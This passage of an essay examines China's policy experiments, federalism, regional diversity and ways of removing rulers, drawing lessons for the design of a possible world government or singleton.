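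The centre could then spread the policies that worked. Without its orders, officials may refuse to copy a rival. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, found that cities with similar economies tended to have similar policies, but that cities adopted slightly fewer of each other's policies when their leaders were competing for the same promotions. Beijing, for example, chose a lottery for car licence plates instead of Shanghai's widely praised auction system. The measured effect is small, but the party tends to send officials with similar careers to similar cities, so rivalry is more likely between the cities with most to learn from each other. An order from the centre removes this problem because obeying it gives no credit to a rival.

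### 633 trials

Wang and Yang collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 policy trials started by 98 central ministries and commissions. The average trial lasted a little over two years and had more than two waves. About 54 percent of the trials ended in a national policy. The collection leaves out local ideas that never reached the centre, so it covers only proposals that some ministry already thought promising. The centre still dropped nearly half of them.

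The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning body that oversees many trials, says that sites should be fairly representative of the country. Wang and Yang compared income per head at trial sites with that in other places in the year before each trial. In 80.7 percent of the trials, the sites were richer on average. In about half, the gap was statistically significant. China's trial of carbon trading, for instance, began in 2011 in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and four other comparatively developed places, and the government extended it to the whole country ten years later without a second wave of trials.

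One innocent reason for starting in richer places is that they may have better administrators, who can give a complicated policy a fair test. But the bias toward richer places was no stronger for complicated trials than for simple ones. It was stronger when the centre was less sure that it would adopt the policy, which is when an accurate result would be most useful.

Wang and Yang estimate that politics accounts for nearly half of the bias. Local leaders with good prospects of promotion entered more trials. When a new minister took office, the provinces where that minister had once worked received 29 percent more of the ministry's trials. Prefectures (the level between province and county) with recent unrest were less likely to be chosen. Avoiding these prefectures may prevent further unrest, but it also makes the places where present policy is going worst among the least likely to test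 an alternative.

Ambitious officials then worked to make their trials succeed. Counties taking part in a trial raised spending in that policy area by about 5 percent, and by more where local leaders had stronger career incentives. When the policies went national, counties that had not taken part made no such increase.

### How a good site inflates a result

The problem can be larger than it seems. Suppose 30 percent of a country's counties are rich and the rest are poor. A new policy raises yearly growth by 2 percentage points in rich counties and lowers it by 0.5 points in poor ones. A ministry tests it in nine rich counties and one poor one, and each of the ten spends extra money that raises its growth by another 0.5 points during the trial.

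| What is measured | Effect on yearly growth, in points |
|---|---|
| True effect on the average county | 0.25 |
| Average of the ten sites, without the extra money | 1.75 |
| Average of the ten sites, with the extra money | 2.25 |
| The same results, reweighted to match the country | 0.75 |

The trial makes the policy look nine times as good as it is. The ministry could correct for the choice of sites by calculating results for rich and poor counties separately and weighting them 30 to 70. That lowers the estimate to 0.75, which is still three times the true effect, because every trial site spent money that other counties won't, and reweighting can't remove the effect of that spending. The result for poor counties also comes from a single county, so a bad harvest or a good mayor there could change it greatly.

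Choosing the sites by lot and fixing their budgets would remove both distortions, apart from chance differences between sites, but a mayor could still work harder during the trial.

### Whether the centre allowed for the bias

These advantages would have done little harm if the central government had discounted them when it judged a trial. Wang and Yang tested whether it did by looking at strokes of luck that didn't make the policy itself any better. Chinese counties earn money by converting farmland for building, and they earn more when interest rates are favourable and their land is flat enough to develop. If such a windfall doubled a trial county's land revenue for a year, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. If a routine change of leaders during the trial brought in an official who was one standard deviation more ambitious, the chance rose by 7.1 points.

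These are small biases rather than wholesale errors, since 54 percent of trials succeeded anyway. But they all work in the same direction, as does the choice of sites.

Wang and Yang also found that when policies went national, their effect on growth elsewhere was 74 percent smaller than their apparent effect at the trial sites. Some of this drop may have other causes. For example, the first city to offer firms a tax break attracts some of them from its neighbours, but that gain disappears when every city offers one. Places that resembled the trial sites gained more from the national policies than other places did.

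One long trial shows how adding waves of test sites can help. Between 2003 and 2013, more than 1,100 counties tested a reform that let provinces deal with them directly, bypassing the prefectures. The early sites were mostly richer than average, and their economies gained. If the government had decided after two years, it would have seen mainly these gains. Later waves brought in poorer counties, which did worse under the reform than before. Wang and Yang calculate that extending the reform to the whole country would have had a net effect of about zero. The trials ended in 2015, and the reform never became national policy.

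Wang and Yang (2025), the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, keeps all three main conclusions, about the choice of sites, the extra effort made during trials and the centre's failure to allow fully for either. It does not claim that China would have done better without trials. A government that imposes policies untested learns nothing about them beforehand, while even a trial biased towards success can expose a policy that fails in the best conditions.

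### Whether decentralisation drove the reforms

Hongbin Cai and Daniel Treisman dispute the usual view that decentralization explains China's economic success. In *Did Government Decentralization Cause China's Economic Miracle?* (2011), they examine the arguments that local experiments, local tax incentives and self-contained regional economies made reform possible, and find none of them convincing. They think good policies emerged from a contest in Beijing between pro-market leaders and conservatives. Local trials gave the reformers evidence to use in that contest, but the decisive events took place among the national leaders.

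The history of household farming gives them some support. Anhui's 1961 trial had much the same design as the one in 1978, but the leadership had changed by then. Wan and Zhao also had allies in Beijing, and both moved into the national government in 1980.

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side. Their collection covers 1.8 million events in 2,568 counties between 1976 and 2005, so it includes changes that local people made before any official document permitted them. Counties far from a railway were more likely to pioneer reforms from below. Members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership, visited these pioneers less often before and during the reforms than places testing the centre's own ideas. Distance from power seems to have made it easier for local officials to break rules.

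Provinces where more people lived under bottom-up reforms also grew faster. A one-standard-deviation increase in adoption was associated with 1.1 percentage points more growth in output per worker over three years, mostly from higher productivity. Reforms that the centre sponsored worked mainly through more investment. This is a correlation across provinces, and those already improving may have been readier to take up new ideas. But nearly 70 percent of counties had started household farming by 1980, before Beijing settled its arguments, which contradicts the claim that the regions contributed little.

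The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute between them suggests. Counties produced and tested the alternatives, and disagreement among the leaders kept any one faction from stopping the trials. Divided leadership was therefore part of the mechanism for correcting errors. A world government whose leaders all agreed could have thousands of self-contained, inventive regions and still stop every trial that embarrassed it, as Mao did in 1962.

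### Trials under Xi Jinping

Xi Jinping took over the party in late 2012 and has favoured what officials call "top-level design", in which the leadership plans reforms before localities act. Wang and Yang count 76 new trials in 2013, the most in any year, and about half as many by 2020.

Luo and colleagues studied policies of all kinds, not just official trials, using 3.7 million documents to trace 115,679 policies from 2004 to 2020. Over the whole period, 82 percent of the policies in local governments' portfolios had started locally. But the share that the centre had initiated or promoted rose from about 30 percent before 2013 to 42 percent afterwards. The number of prefectures that a typical new central policy reached within three years nearly tripled, from about ten. The wording of local documents also became about twice as close to the centre's.

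Career incentives changed at the same time. Before 2013, an official who was one standard deviation more innovative than average was 8.2 percent more likely to be promoted, and quick compliance with central policies made no difference. Within three years, innovation no longer improved an official's chances. After 2013, officials who complied more readily were 7.8 percent more likely to be promoted. Xi also set up central leading groups for particular policy areas, and local governments followed the centre more closely in each area after its group appeared.

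In a summary under the same title, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) estimate what this has cost in industrial policy, where the government's aim is clear enough to measure. Policies set by the central government suited local industries 18 to 22 percent less well than those local governments had chosen. In some provinces with little wind, central targets led to wind farms that could not cover their costs. Centralisation helped policies spread between rival officials, but the researchers put its costs at more than four times its benefits, including about 400 billion yuan in lost output. That estimate depends on many assumptions and leaves out aims such as national security, for which a government might accept a poorer local fit.

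Some researchers doubt that experimentation has declined. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* examines two cities' attempts to attract foreign investment and concludes that experimenting has become an obligation, because the centre now steers local governments into running trials. In *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, Tsai and Lin describe a process in which the centre publishes a document that sets a direction, and local governments write policies to fit it and report back on how they worked. Such a system can still improve the details of a policy, but it is less likely to reveal that the direction was wrong, because officials who had to run the trial, and whose promotion depends on compliance, have little to gain from saying so.

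### What a world order could copy

A world government could most easily copy the parts of China's approach that need nothing from outside the country. Villages in Anhui, for example, could compare their harvests with those of a nearby commune. A world government with many nearly self-contained regions could test farming, schooling or welfare policies in the same way. It could also improve on China's trials by publishing failures and continuing each trial until poorer and more troubled regions have been included.

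The special economic zones would be much harder to reproduce in a world state. Shenzhen lies next to Hong Kong, then a British colony, whose firms supplied much of its early investment. Foreign companies judged the zone's rules when they decided whether to put money in, and the centre could not order them to invest. Under a world government, regions could still compete for private investment if the centre let them, but every investor would be subject to the centre's authority. China's leaders could also go abroad to see how far behind the country was, whatever their own pilot sites reported.

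China's trials have also been limited to policies and have not tested the party's right to rule. A designer of a world order would want to go beyond that limit. Wang's *Laboratories of Authoritarianism* includes competitive elections as a case study alongside household farming and the zones. In 1998 the township of Buyun in Sichuan let its residents elect their head of government directly. Central authorities judged such elections unconstitutional without asking whether Buyun was better governed afterwards, and the elections did not spread.

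Even when a trial gives contrary results, the central government can keep an ordinary policy it is committed to. Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi, tested a two-child rule from 1985. Births did not surge as officials had feared, but the one-child policy remained for thirty years after the trial began. A constitution could require the government to publish its response to a completed trial, or to put the result before an elected assembly, though neither requirement would force it to change the policy.

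The change after 2013 is the more serious warning for anyone who wants this system to last. The leadership weakened local innovation by changing what it rewarded, and officials adjusted within about three years. It did not have to abolish provinces or amend the constitution. Any new leader could do the same in a world order that appoints its regional governors. Regions that elect their governors and raise enough of their own taxes to pay for a trial would be less exposed. They would also be harder for the centre to organise, so fewer of their discoveries might spread.

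## Keeping regions different and the centre limited

China's local governments lost much of their freedom to experiment within about three years, because the leaders who had allowed it began to reward obedience instead. Anyone designing a world order in which regions keep producing alternatives has to protect them against a similar reversal. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain an "internal ecology" of different societies, and that a superintelligent one might act only as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions, such as security, leaving the rest to its inhabitants.

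### Diversity and the minimal enforcer

A centre can permit differences between regions without doing anything, but those differences may fade. Officials attend the same universities, companies lobby for a single set of rules, and regions copy whatever is in fashion. To maintain diversity, the centre would sometimes have to act, perhaps by paying a region to keep a school system that everyone else had dropped. A minimal enforcer wouldn't do that, so keeping regions different partly conflicts with limiting the centre. Keeping the old system may also be unfair to people in that region who want the new schools. It seems acceptable for the centre to pay regions that volunteer, but not to forbid a region to change.

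A minimal enforcer has no farm policy, so it can't ruin the world's harvests with a bad theory of farming. But the background conditions apply everywhere, so a mistake in them would still be a correlated error. Even a short list of tasks may also need a large apparatus. Enforcing a ban on engineered pathogens, for example, could mean inspecting every laboratory on Earth, and every home if the equipment became cheap enough.

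### World federalism and subsidiarity

World federalists want a democratic world government that handles global matters and leaves everything else to its member states. In 1947 more than fifty federalist organisations agreed on a programme at Montreux in Switzerland. The federation they proposed would apply its laws directly to individuals, raise its own taxes and have its own armed forces, while member states would keep only enough weapons for policing.

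The usual rule for dividing powers between the centre and the regions is subsidiarity, under which the lowest level of government that can handle a decision should make it. A town can choose its school meals, but protecting the fish in an ocean requires a higher level of government. In a unitary state, the centre lends powers to the regions and can take them back. Under subsidiarity, power passes upwards, and the centre has to show that a problem is too big for the regions.

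Someone still has to judge which level of government can handle a problem. In the European Union, national parliaments can object that a proposed law breaks the rule. If the objections reach a threshold, usually a third of the parliaments' votes, the European Commission must review its own proposal, but may then keep it. Parliaments reached the threshold three times between 2012 and 2016. The Commission withdrew a proposal on the right to strike and kept the other two, on a European prosecutor and on workers posted abroad.

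### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a failing organisation, leaving it (exit) and trying to change it from inside (voice). Exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. Nigeria's state railway lost its most demanding customers to lorries and could ignore the loss because the treasury covered its deficits. But exit can also strengthen voice. When East Germans fled through Hungary in 1989, their departure encouraged those who stayed behind to march.

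Charles Tiebout modelled exit in 1956. In his model, towns offer different combinations of taxes and services, and households move to the town they like best, which reveals what they want without a vote. Tiebout assumed that there are many towns, that people know about all of them and can move freely, that jobs don't limit where people live, and that one town's services don't affect its neighbours.

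Movement between regions also makes them harder to compare. Suppose pupils in two equally large regions average 100 points on a test, and the schools are equally good. A tenth of the first region's families hear a rumour that the second region's schools are better and move there, and their children average 120. The first region's average falls to about 98 and the second's rises to about 102. The rumour now looks true, although the schools are still equally good. An order that relies both on people being free to leave and on comparing regions therefore has to track individual pupils as well as regional averages.

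Robert Nozick extended the idea from towns to whole ways of life in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his framework, people may found communities as strict, communal or religious as they like, but may not force anyone to join or stay. Nobody knows which society is best for everyone, so he wants people to try many and abandon the bad ones. A central authority would stop communities from conquering one another and would protect the right to leave. This authority resembles Bostrom's minimal enforcer, with free exit as one of the background conditions. Nozick recognises the problem that a community could raise children in ignorance of the alternatives. He says little about how to stop the central authority from exceeding its role.

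Researchers know less about voice. The legal scholar Roderick Hills observes that most writing on federalism in public choice, which applies economic reasoning to politics, focuses far more on people who move between jurisdictions than on how voters and politicians behave differently in a federation.

### Foot voting in a world state

In a Cato Institute essay, Ilya Somin calls moving to a better-governed place "voting with your feet". A single ballot almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues. People have a strong reason to research where to live, because their choice decides the outcome for at least their own household. Under a world state, they could no longer choose between governments at the highest level. Critics of that state would have to persuade a majority of the world's voters, who Somin expects would know even less about their government's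 policies than voters do now.

Somin concedes that a world government could also increase foot voting by opening national borders. The increase could be large, because fewer than 4 percent of people live outside the country where they were born, and many others would move if a richer country admitted them. But he doubts that a world government would reliably open those borders, because many governments restrict movement even inside their own countries. China's household registration system, for example, has long limited migrants' access to schools and health care in the cities where they work. He also argues that states can admit more migrants without a world government.

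If a world state opened its internal borders, most people would have more choice than they have today about anything regions decided, but none about what the centre decided. A small centre with open borders might therefore give people more freedom to escape rules by moving than they have now. A world government that set most taxes and laws itself would give them much less, because they would find the same rules wherever they went.

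### How policies spread between American states

In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis wrote that one courageous state could serve as a laboratory, trying new social policies without risk to the rest of the country. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, explained why states might leave the experiments to others. Politicians seeking re-election risk blame if a new policy fails, while politicians elsewhere can wait and copy it if it works. Governments that don't coordinate may also duplicate one another's trials.

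Elections may instead lead a central government to experiment too much. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, point out that a candidate for central office can lose some regions and still win. Suppose a policy has a one-in-five chance of working, and a region that adopts it gains 10 units a year if it works and loses 12 if it fails. One of three regions tests it for a year, and if it works, all three use it for a second year. Over the two years, the test region expects to lose 5.6 units and the others expect to gain 2 each, so the combined expected loss is 1.6. A candidate who needs only two regions can still win by promising to run the trial in the third. In their model, centralisation usually produces too much experimentation and decentralisation too little. A world constitution could require a test region's consent, although a poor region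 might consent only because it needed the money.

American states copy one another, but which states they copy has changed. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, traced 602 policies from the 1950s to 2020. For each state that had not yet passed a law, they checked whether the states that had were concentrated among those most similar to it, and estimated how much this concentration raised the odds that the state would follow. The table shows their estimates converted into percentages, relative to a law whose earlier adopters were spread at random.

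| Where earlier adopters were bunched | Rise in the odds, 1970s | Rise in the odds, 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby states | 43% | 52% |
| States with similar presidential votes | 11% | 62% |
| States run by the same party | no consistent effect | 90% |

The 11 percent is small enough to be chance. The last row covers states where one party held the governorship and both houses of the legislature. These are mostly correlations, and neighbouring states may adopt the same law because they have the same problem. But controlling for voters' opinions and migration between states barely reduced the effect of party control. Before 1990, a state's switch to one-party rule had no partisan effect on new laws. Since then, it has raised the yearly chance of passing a given law that suits the governing party by about 2 percentage points, relative to one that suits its opponents. The average yearly chance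 for any given law was about 5 percent.

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, shows how people can lose out when regions make their own choices. When the federal government first offered it to the states in 1966, a state's politics did not predict how soon it joined. After 2010 the federal government offered to pay the whole cost of covering newly eligible people until 2016, and 90 percent later. Republican states mostly held back, although a larger share of their people stood to benefit than elsewhere.

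Policy differences between American states have grown since the 1970s across 16 areas, including taxes and abortion, according to Grumbach's *From Backwaters to Major Policymakers*. But states seem less willing to learn from those run by the other party. DellaVigna and Kim also found that party had come to influence the spread of both effective and ineffective policies. A world with two hundred self-governing regions and two worldwide parties might run only two experiments on many questions. Rules that protect regional powers wouldn't prevent this, because the regions would be following their parties by choice.

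### Why federations centralise

In the Cato Institute essay, Somin warns that limits on federal power tend to give way in a crisis, and that politicians of every party defend them only when it suits them. His examples are the United States, Canada and Australia. American federal spending has risen from about 3 percent of GDP in 1929 to more than 20 percent now. Australia's national government took over income tax from the states in 1942, officially for the duration of the war, and the states never got it back.

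Canada fits the claim badly. Its 1867 constitution let the national government cancel any provincial law, and the government cancelled more than a hundred, the last in 1943. The power remains, but using it now would cause a political crisis. Quebec's French-speaking majority would resist, and national parties have usually wanted Quebec's votes. India's national government has dismissed state governments more than a hundred times since 1950, but much less often since the Supreme Court tightened the conditions in 1994. Coalition governments in Delhi had also come to depend on regional parties. Politics can therefore reverse the tendency to centralise.

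Even a small yearly risk matters in an order that may last for centuries. Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 percent chance each year of turning into a dictatorship. On that assumption, the chance of dictatorship within a century is 63 percent. Somin gives it as 37 percent, which is the chance that the government stays democratic. The same arithmetic applies to a federal limit with a 1 percent chance each year of breaking for good.

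### What makes a centre keep its promise

De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, argue that every federation faces two dangers, that the centre may overwhelm the regions and that the regions may undermine the federation by each leaving the work to the others. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* adds that guarding against one danger makes the other worse. It suggests that in Russia, a centre that is too strong can take so much from the regions that they no longer gain from the federal bargain. Vladimir Putin ended direct elections for regional governors in 2004, using the recent terrorist attack on a school in Beslan as justification.

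A constitution can limit the centre's powers, but somebody has to act if the centre exceeds them. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats this as a coordination problem among citizens. Limits last when officials do better by respecting them, which happens only if enough people will resist a breach together.

Suppose two regions have 8 units each, and the centre considers taking 4 from the first. Each region that resists uses up 1 unit, and resistance succeeds only if both resist. The first region won't resist alone, since it would lose 5 units instead of 4. In the present dispute, the second region keeps 8 units if it stays out and 7 if it helps. But staying out would leave it without an ally if the centre later tried to take 4 units from it too. Helping is therefore worthwhile if the second region thinks the chance of a later attempt is above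 25 percent. The centre can raise that threshold to 50 percent by giving the second region 1 of the 4 units for staying out.

A written constitution can help by defining in advance what counts as a breach. "The centre may not tax incomes" works better than "the centre shall respect the regions", because each region can expect the others to recognise a violation too. Clear wording doesn't stop the centre from bribing regions, though, and a centre that controls most of the money can also punish regions that oppose it. Weingast, in *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism*, argues that central governments in developing countries have an incentive to build highly centralised federations because doing so gives them more discretion over who receives benefits.

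Weingast also applies his theory to England's Glorious Revolution. By 1688 James II had alienated both main political groups, the Whigs and the Tories, and leading members of each invited William of Orange to intervene. The Bill of Rights of 1689 then barred future monarchs from repeating certain acts, including taxing without Parliament's consent. The rival groups had agreed on limits to the monarch's power, but they also had the help of William's Dutch army of roughly 15,000. Opponents of a world government would have no outside state to ask for an army.

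### Mutual restraint without a world ruler

The political theorist Daniel Deudney tries to avoid putting one authority above the regions. His *Bounding Power* (2007) argues that people need protection from both anarchy and hierarchy, and describes a third arrangement he calls "negarchy", in which the members of a union restrain one another. As *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* explains, he thinks the danger of nuclear war gives states a reason to unite, as smaller communities did when war between them became suicidal, but he does not think this is inevitable. He wants a small union that restrains and spreads power, as the founders of the United States intended.

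His model is the American union before the Civil War. The states had their own militias, and even in 1860 the federal army had only about 16,000 soldiers for a country of 31 million people. The union kept general peace among its members for about seventy years without a strong central state. Then eleven states seceded, and at least 620,000 people died in the war that brought them back.

That union also preserved slavery, one of the worst errors in American history. Southern states could block any national move to abolish it, and the constitution required free states to return people who had escaped, which was the opposite of Nozick's right to leave. Slavery ended after the federal government built an army large enough to defeat the South. The power that lets regions resist a bad centre also lets them resist a good one. A designer could reduce this danger by having the centre enforce a short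 list of individual rights, starting with the right to leave, though the centre would then need enough force to protect people from their own regional governments.

### The objection from definition

By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can prevent any internal threat to its supremacy. Critics can argue that this undermines every safeguard discussed so far. A region can enforce a limit on the centre only if it could defeat the centre in a dispute over that limit, in which case the centre is not a singleton. Any limit on a singleton would then last only as long as the singleton chose to respect it.

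Defenders can reply that the singleton need not be the central government. Bostrom says that a singleton need not be monolithic, and the United States is one state even though its president, Congress and courts can block one another. If the singleton is the whole constitutional system, including the regions, then a president who ignores the constitution is an internal threat to it, and defeating him would protect the limits on the central government.

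Whether this works depends on how the system divides its power. Suppose the centre controls 40 percent of the world's military strength and each of ten regions controls 6 percent, and the stronger side always wins. If eight regions rebel, the centre and the other two can defeat them by 52 to 48. If the centre breaks the constitution, seven regions can defeat it by 42 to 40, provided the other three stay out. If those three help the centre, it wins by 58 to 42. The system can therefore restrain both the centre and the regions, but only if most of its members agree on who broke the rules, which is Weingast's coordination problem again. Nine regions together could defeat everyone else, so it would make sense to let nine regions amend the constitution legally.

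The numbers would matter little if only one side had nuclear weapons. The Cato Institute essay warns that a world government with a monopoly on them could destroy a rebellious city to deter others. If every region had nuclear weapons, no agency could be sure of its supremacy, and the order would no longer be a singleton. The separated powers could dismantle the weapons or require several of their members to authorise any launch.

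The reply from separated powers therefore shows that a singleton can have enforceable limits, but the reply has two weaknesses. The parts may stop being separate, for instance when one party controls the central government and most of the regions. And if the parts split into two sides of similar strength, the order may not be able to prevent a threat to its existence, so it may not have been a singleton. Deudney's union is a borderline case for the same reason. It has no ruler above its members, but it would count as one agency if they would reliably act together against anyone who broke the rules.

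Another problem with the objection is that a region may not need to be able to win. It may be enough that the centre would lose more than it gained from a breach. If the centre would gain 4 units by seizing a region's taxes but lose 6 to strikes and unpaid taxes elsewhere, it has a reason to leave the region alone even though it could crush all resistance. Canada's government still respects its provinces' laws for roughly this reason. But this protection weakens when the centre needs less from its people. A superintelligent enforcer that ran its own factories and police would not need people's taxes or soldiers. If it were also a single mind, it would have no separate branches to restrain it, and its limits would last only as long as its goals favoured them.

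## Removing rulers without outside help

Even a world government that keeps to its limits may have incompetent or brutal rulers. Karl Popper's test of a government was whether people could remove such rulers without bloodshed, and he made this the central question of politics. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that philosophers since Plato were wrong to ask who should rule, because any way of choosing rulers will sometimes choose bad ones.

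On this view, elections matter more for dismissing bad leaders than for finding good ones. In a 1988 essay for *The Economist*, Popper opposed proportional representation because it tends to produce coalitions, which can return a party to office after voters have punished it. A world parliament would have parties from every continent, so it would probably depend on coalitions. Its designers could let voters elect a president directly, but parliaments usually find a president harder to remove between elections than a prime minister.

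### What voters have to notice

Goldstein and Salib argue for keeping democracy in the far future partly because it corrects errors. On their account, voters only have to see that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy is best. The losers step down because they expect another chance to win. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in future because a wider range of possible futures makes it harder to be sure which policies will work, and because a bad policy could last longer without regular changes of power, for example under dictators who live for centuries.

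Voters can more easily tell that their country is doing badly when they can compare it with others. Suppose a bad government lowers yearly growth by 1 percentage point and a good one raises it by 1. Worldwide luck typically moves growth by 2 points either way, and local luck by 1. Voters with many neighbours can subtract the worldwide luck, because it affects every country. If luck follows a normal distribution, they will then see below-par growth under a bad government 84 percent of the time. Under a world government, local luck mostly cancels out, but voters can't subtract the worldwide luck because they have no other country to compare with. They would see below-par growth under a bad government only 69 percent of the time, and would wrongly blame a good one 31 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for voters with neighbours.

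Real voters don't compare their country with its neighbours this carefully. The economist Andrew Leigh studied 268 national elections between 1978 and 1999 and found that governments' chances of re-election rose more when the world economy boomed than when they outperformed it. Researchers still disagree about how much voters compare their country with others. A world electorate might therefore lose less than the calculation implies, but only because voters in national elections already judge their governments imprecisely.

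Voters can recognise a war, a famine or runaway prices by remembering what life was like before, even with no neighbouring country for comparison. Goldstein and Salib's argument therefore works well for sudden failures that hurt most people, but less well for slow failures or ones that hurt only a minority. If a policy ruins a region with a tenth of the world's voters, and all of them vote against the government, the government can still win with 56 percent of the vote everywhere else.

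Goldstein and Salib also warn that giving AI systems votes could break elections. People can produce AIs cheaply and shape their preferences, so whoever bought the most computing power could decide the result. Goldstein and Salib suggest excluding AIs that just follow a person's orders, or capping the share of the vote that AIs can hold. A government that decided which AIs qualified could still create its own majority.

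### How totalitarian regimes ended

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considers rulers whom nobody can vote out. He uses "totalitarian" for governments that try to remake human nature, and argues that most of their brutality served this aim and was not needed to keep power.

Caplan wrote in a preview of the chapter for Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after twelve years. Killing in the Soviet Union fell sharply after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let people in China return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

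Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes are vulnerable at succession, because they last only if each generation of leaders is as committed as the one before. A regime could protect that commitment by isolating its future leaders, but a country with more advanced rivals would then fall dangerously behind. It therefore has to let promising officials see the outside world, which can weaken their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with and no outside world that could weaken its officials' faith. Caplan therefore sees movement towards world government as the main political danger, and any technology that helps solve the problem of succession as the main technological danger.

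In a later Econlib post (2010), he argues that Gorbachev's generation lost power because they were not ruthless enough. He writes that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered active dissidents and gradually moved on to anyone who had ever visited the West. In a divided world, the regime would lose many of its best-informed engineers and diplomats in such a purge. A singleton would have nobody to purge for that reason, because there would be no outside world to visit.

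Caplan puts a 5 percent chance on a world totalitarian government that emerges within the next thousand years and lasts at least a thousand more, though he admits this involves guesswork. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours considers the risk much lower in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, but it takes him to mean a regime that never ends. In another article, it roughly calculates a risk below 1 percent for about the next century. That hardly contradicts Caplan, since a constant risk that adds up to 5 percent over a thousand years is about 0.5 percent per century.

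Levitsky and Way (2022), in *Revolution and Dictatorship*, describe autocracies born of violent revolution as extraordinarily durable. Rivals did not bring most of these regimes down quickly. Soviet communism lasted 74 years and, by Levitsky and Way's count, Mexico's revolutionary regime lasted 85. The revolutionary regimes in China, Cuba and Vietnam have survived for more than six decades.

Stalin's successors also had a domestic reason to ease the terror, since they had spent years afraid that he would have them shot. Within a month of his death in March 1953, they announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. A world dictator's inner circle might tire of terror for the same reason, but they might not choose a reformer to replace him. Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, agrees that the successions after Stalin and Mao produced more reform-minded leaders, but disputes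 the usual account of how Khrushchev and Deng won. In his book on these struggles, he stresses prestige, manipulation and coercion. If such contests decide who rules, getting a reformer is largely a matter of luck.

Caplan's cases also meet a lower standard than Popper's test. Deng ended much of what made Mao's rule totalitarian, and hundreds of millions of people became better off, but they still could not vote the Communist Party out.

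### What a ruler's death changes

A ruler's effect on economic growth is hard to measure, because a slump can cause a coup or an election defeat, and growth may then recover whoever takes over. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders since the Second World War who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of these deaths was essentially random. They compared the change in growth around each death with how much growth normally varied in that country.

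Jones and Olken found that growth shifted more after leaders' deaths than chance could explain. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth. The effect appeared in autocracies, especially those where no party or legislature could contest the leader's decisions. They found none in democracies, but they had few deaths of democratic leaders to study and could have missed a modest effect.

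Growth rose after some leaders' deaths and fell after others. A draft by Jones and Olken (2004) reported that growth appeared to improve after autocrats died, but the summary of the 2005 version does not mention this. If a world dictator died, the next ruler would come from the same pool of candidates and could be worse.

A death changes the ruler far more often than it changes the system. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor looked at all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. In Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016) they report what happened next:

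| | After a natural death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime still in power a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime still in power five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the same year | 6% | 32% |

When a ruler's death did end the regime, a new autocracy followed in 70 percent of cases. Only about 4 percent of all the deaths led to democracy within a year, compared with roughly a quarter of the other exits. Those exits include coups and revolts, which often end the regime themselves, so the gap doesn't mean that a natural death protects a regime. But the figures give little support to the hope that a world dictatorship would end when its founder died. The people around a dead ruler usually owe their positions to the system and have good reason to agree on a successor quickly.

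When President Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the chairman of the Senate should have taken over under the constitution, but the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, did so instead. His government later made a large correction by ending the mass use of forced labour in the cotton harvest. In 2023 it also adopted constitutional changes that reset his term count.

Rulers who die in office have ruled for 16 years on average. Over 16 years, Jones and Olken's 1.5 percentage points of annual growth would make an economy about a quarter larger or smaller. Under a world dictator, that difference would apply to the whole world's income.

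### How much outsiders have mattered

Somin's essay for the Cato Institute argues that free rival states have been the greatest threat to totalitarian regimes, either overthrowing them or setting an example. Eastern Europe in 1989 is the usual evidence, but foreign power had also kept those regimes in place. ChinaFile's *The Anatomy of Collapse* points out that the Soviet army, which had crushed the Hungarian revolution in 1956, ultimately guaranteed their survival, and that Gorbachev was the real head of each system. In a world state, the centre could prop up a hated regional government just as Moscow did, and no foreign power could stop it.

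Invasion has a poor record of producing democracy. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten found in 2013 that governments imposed by foreign powers rarely became democratic, though West Germany and Japan did. Trade, travel and media links to the West seem to have done more. In an earlier book, Levitsky and Way followed 35 regimes that held unfair elections after the Cold War. Those with dense links of this kind usually democratised, even where the domestic opposition was weak.

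Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's comparison of 323 violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 is the most encouraging evidence that people could remove a world government without outside help. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time, twice as often as the violent ones. Help from foreign governments improved the odds of violent campaigns but made no clear difference to nonviolent ones. Soldiers and police who changed sides made a large difference. However, all these campaigns took place in a world of many states, where campaigners could write to foreign newspapers and governments had to consider how foreign lenders would react.

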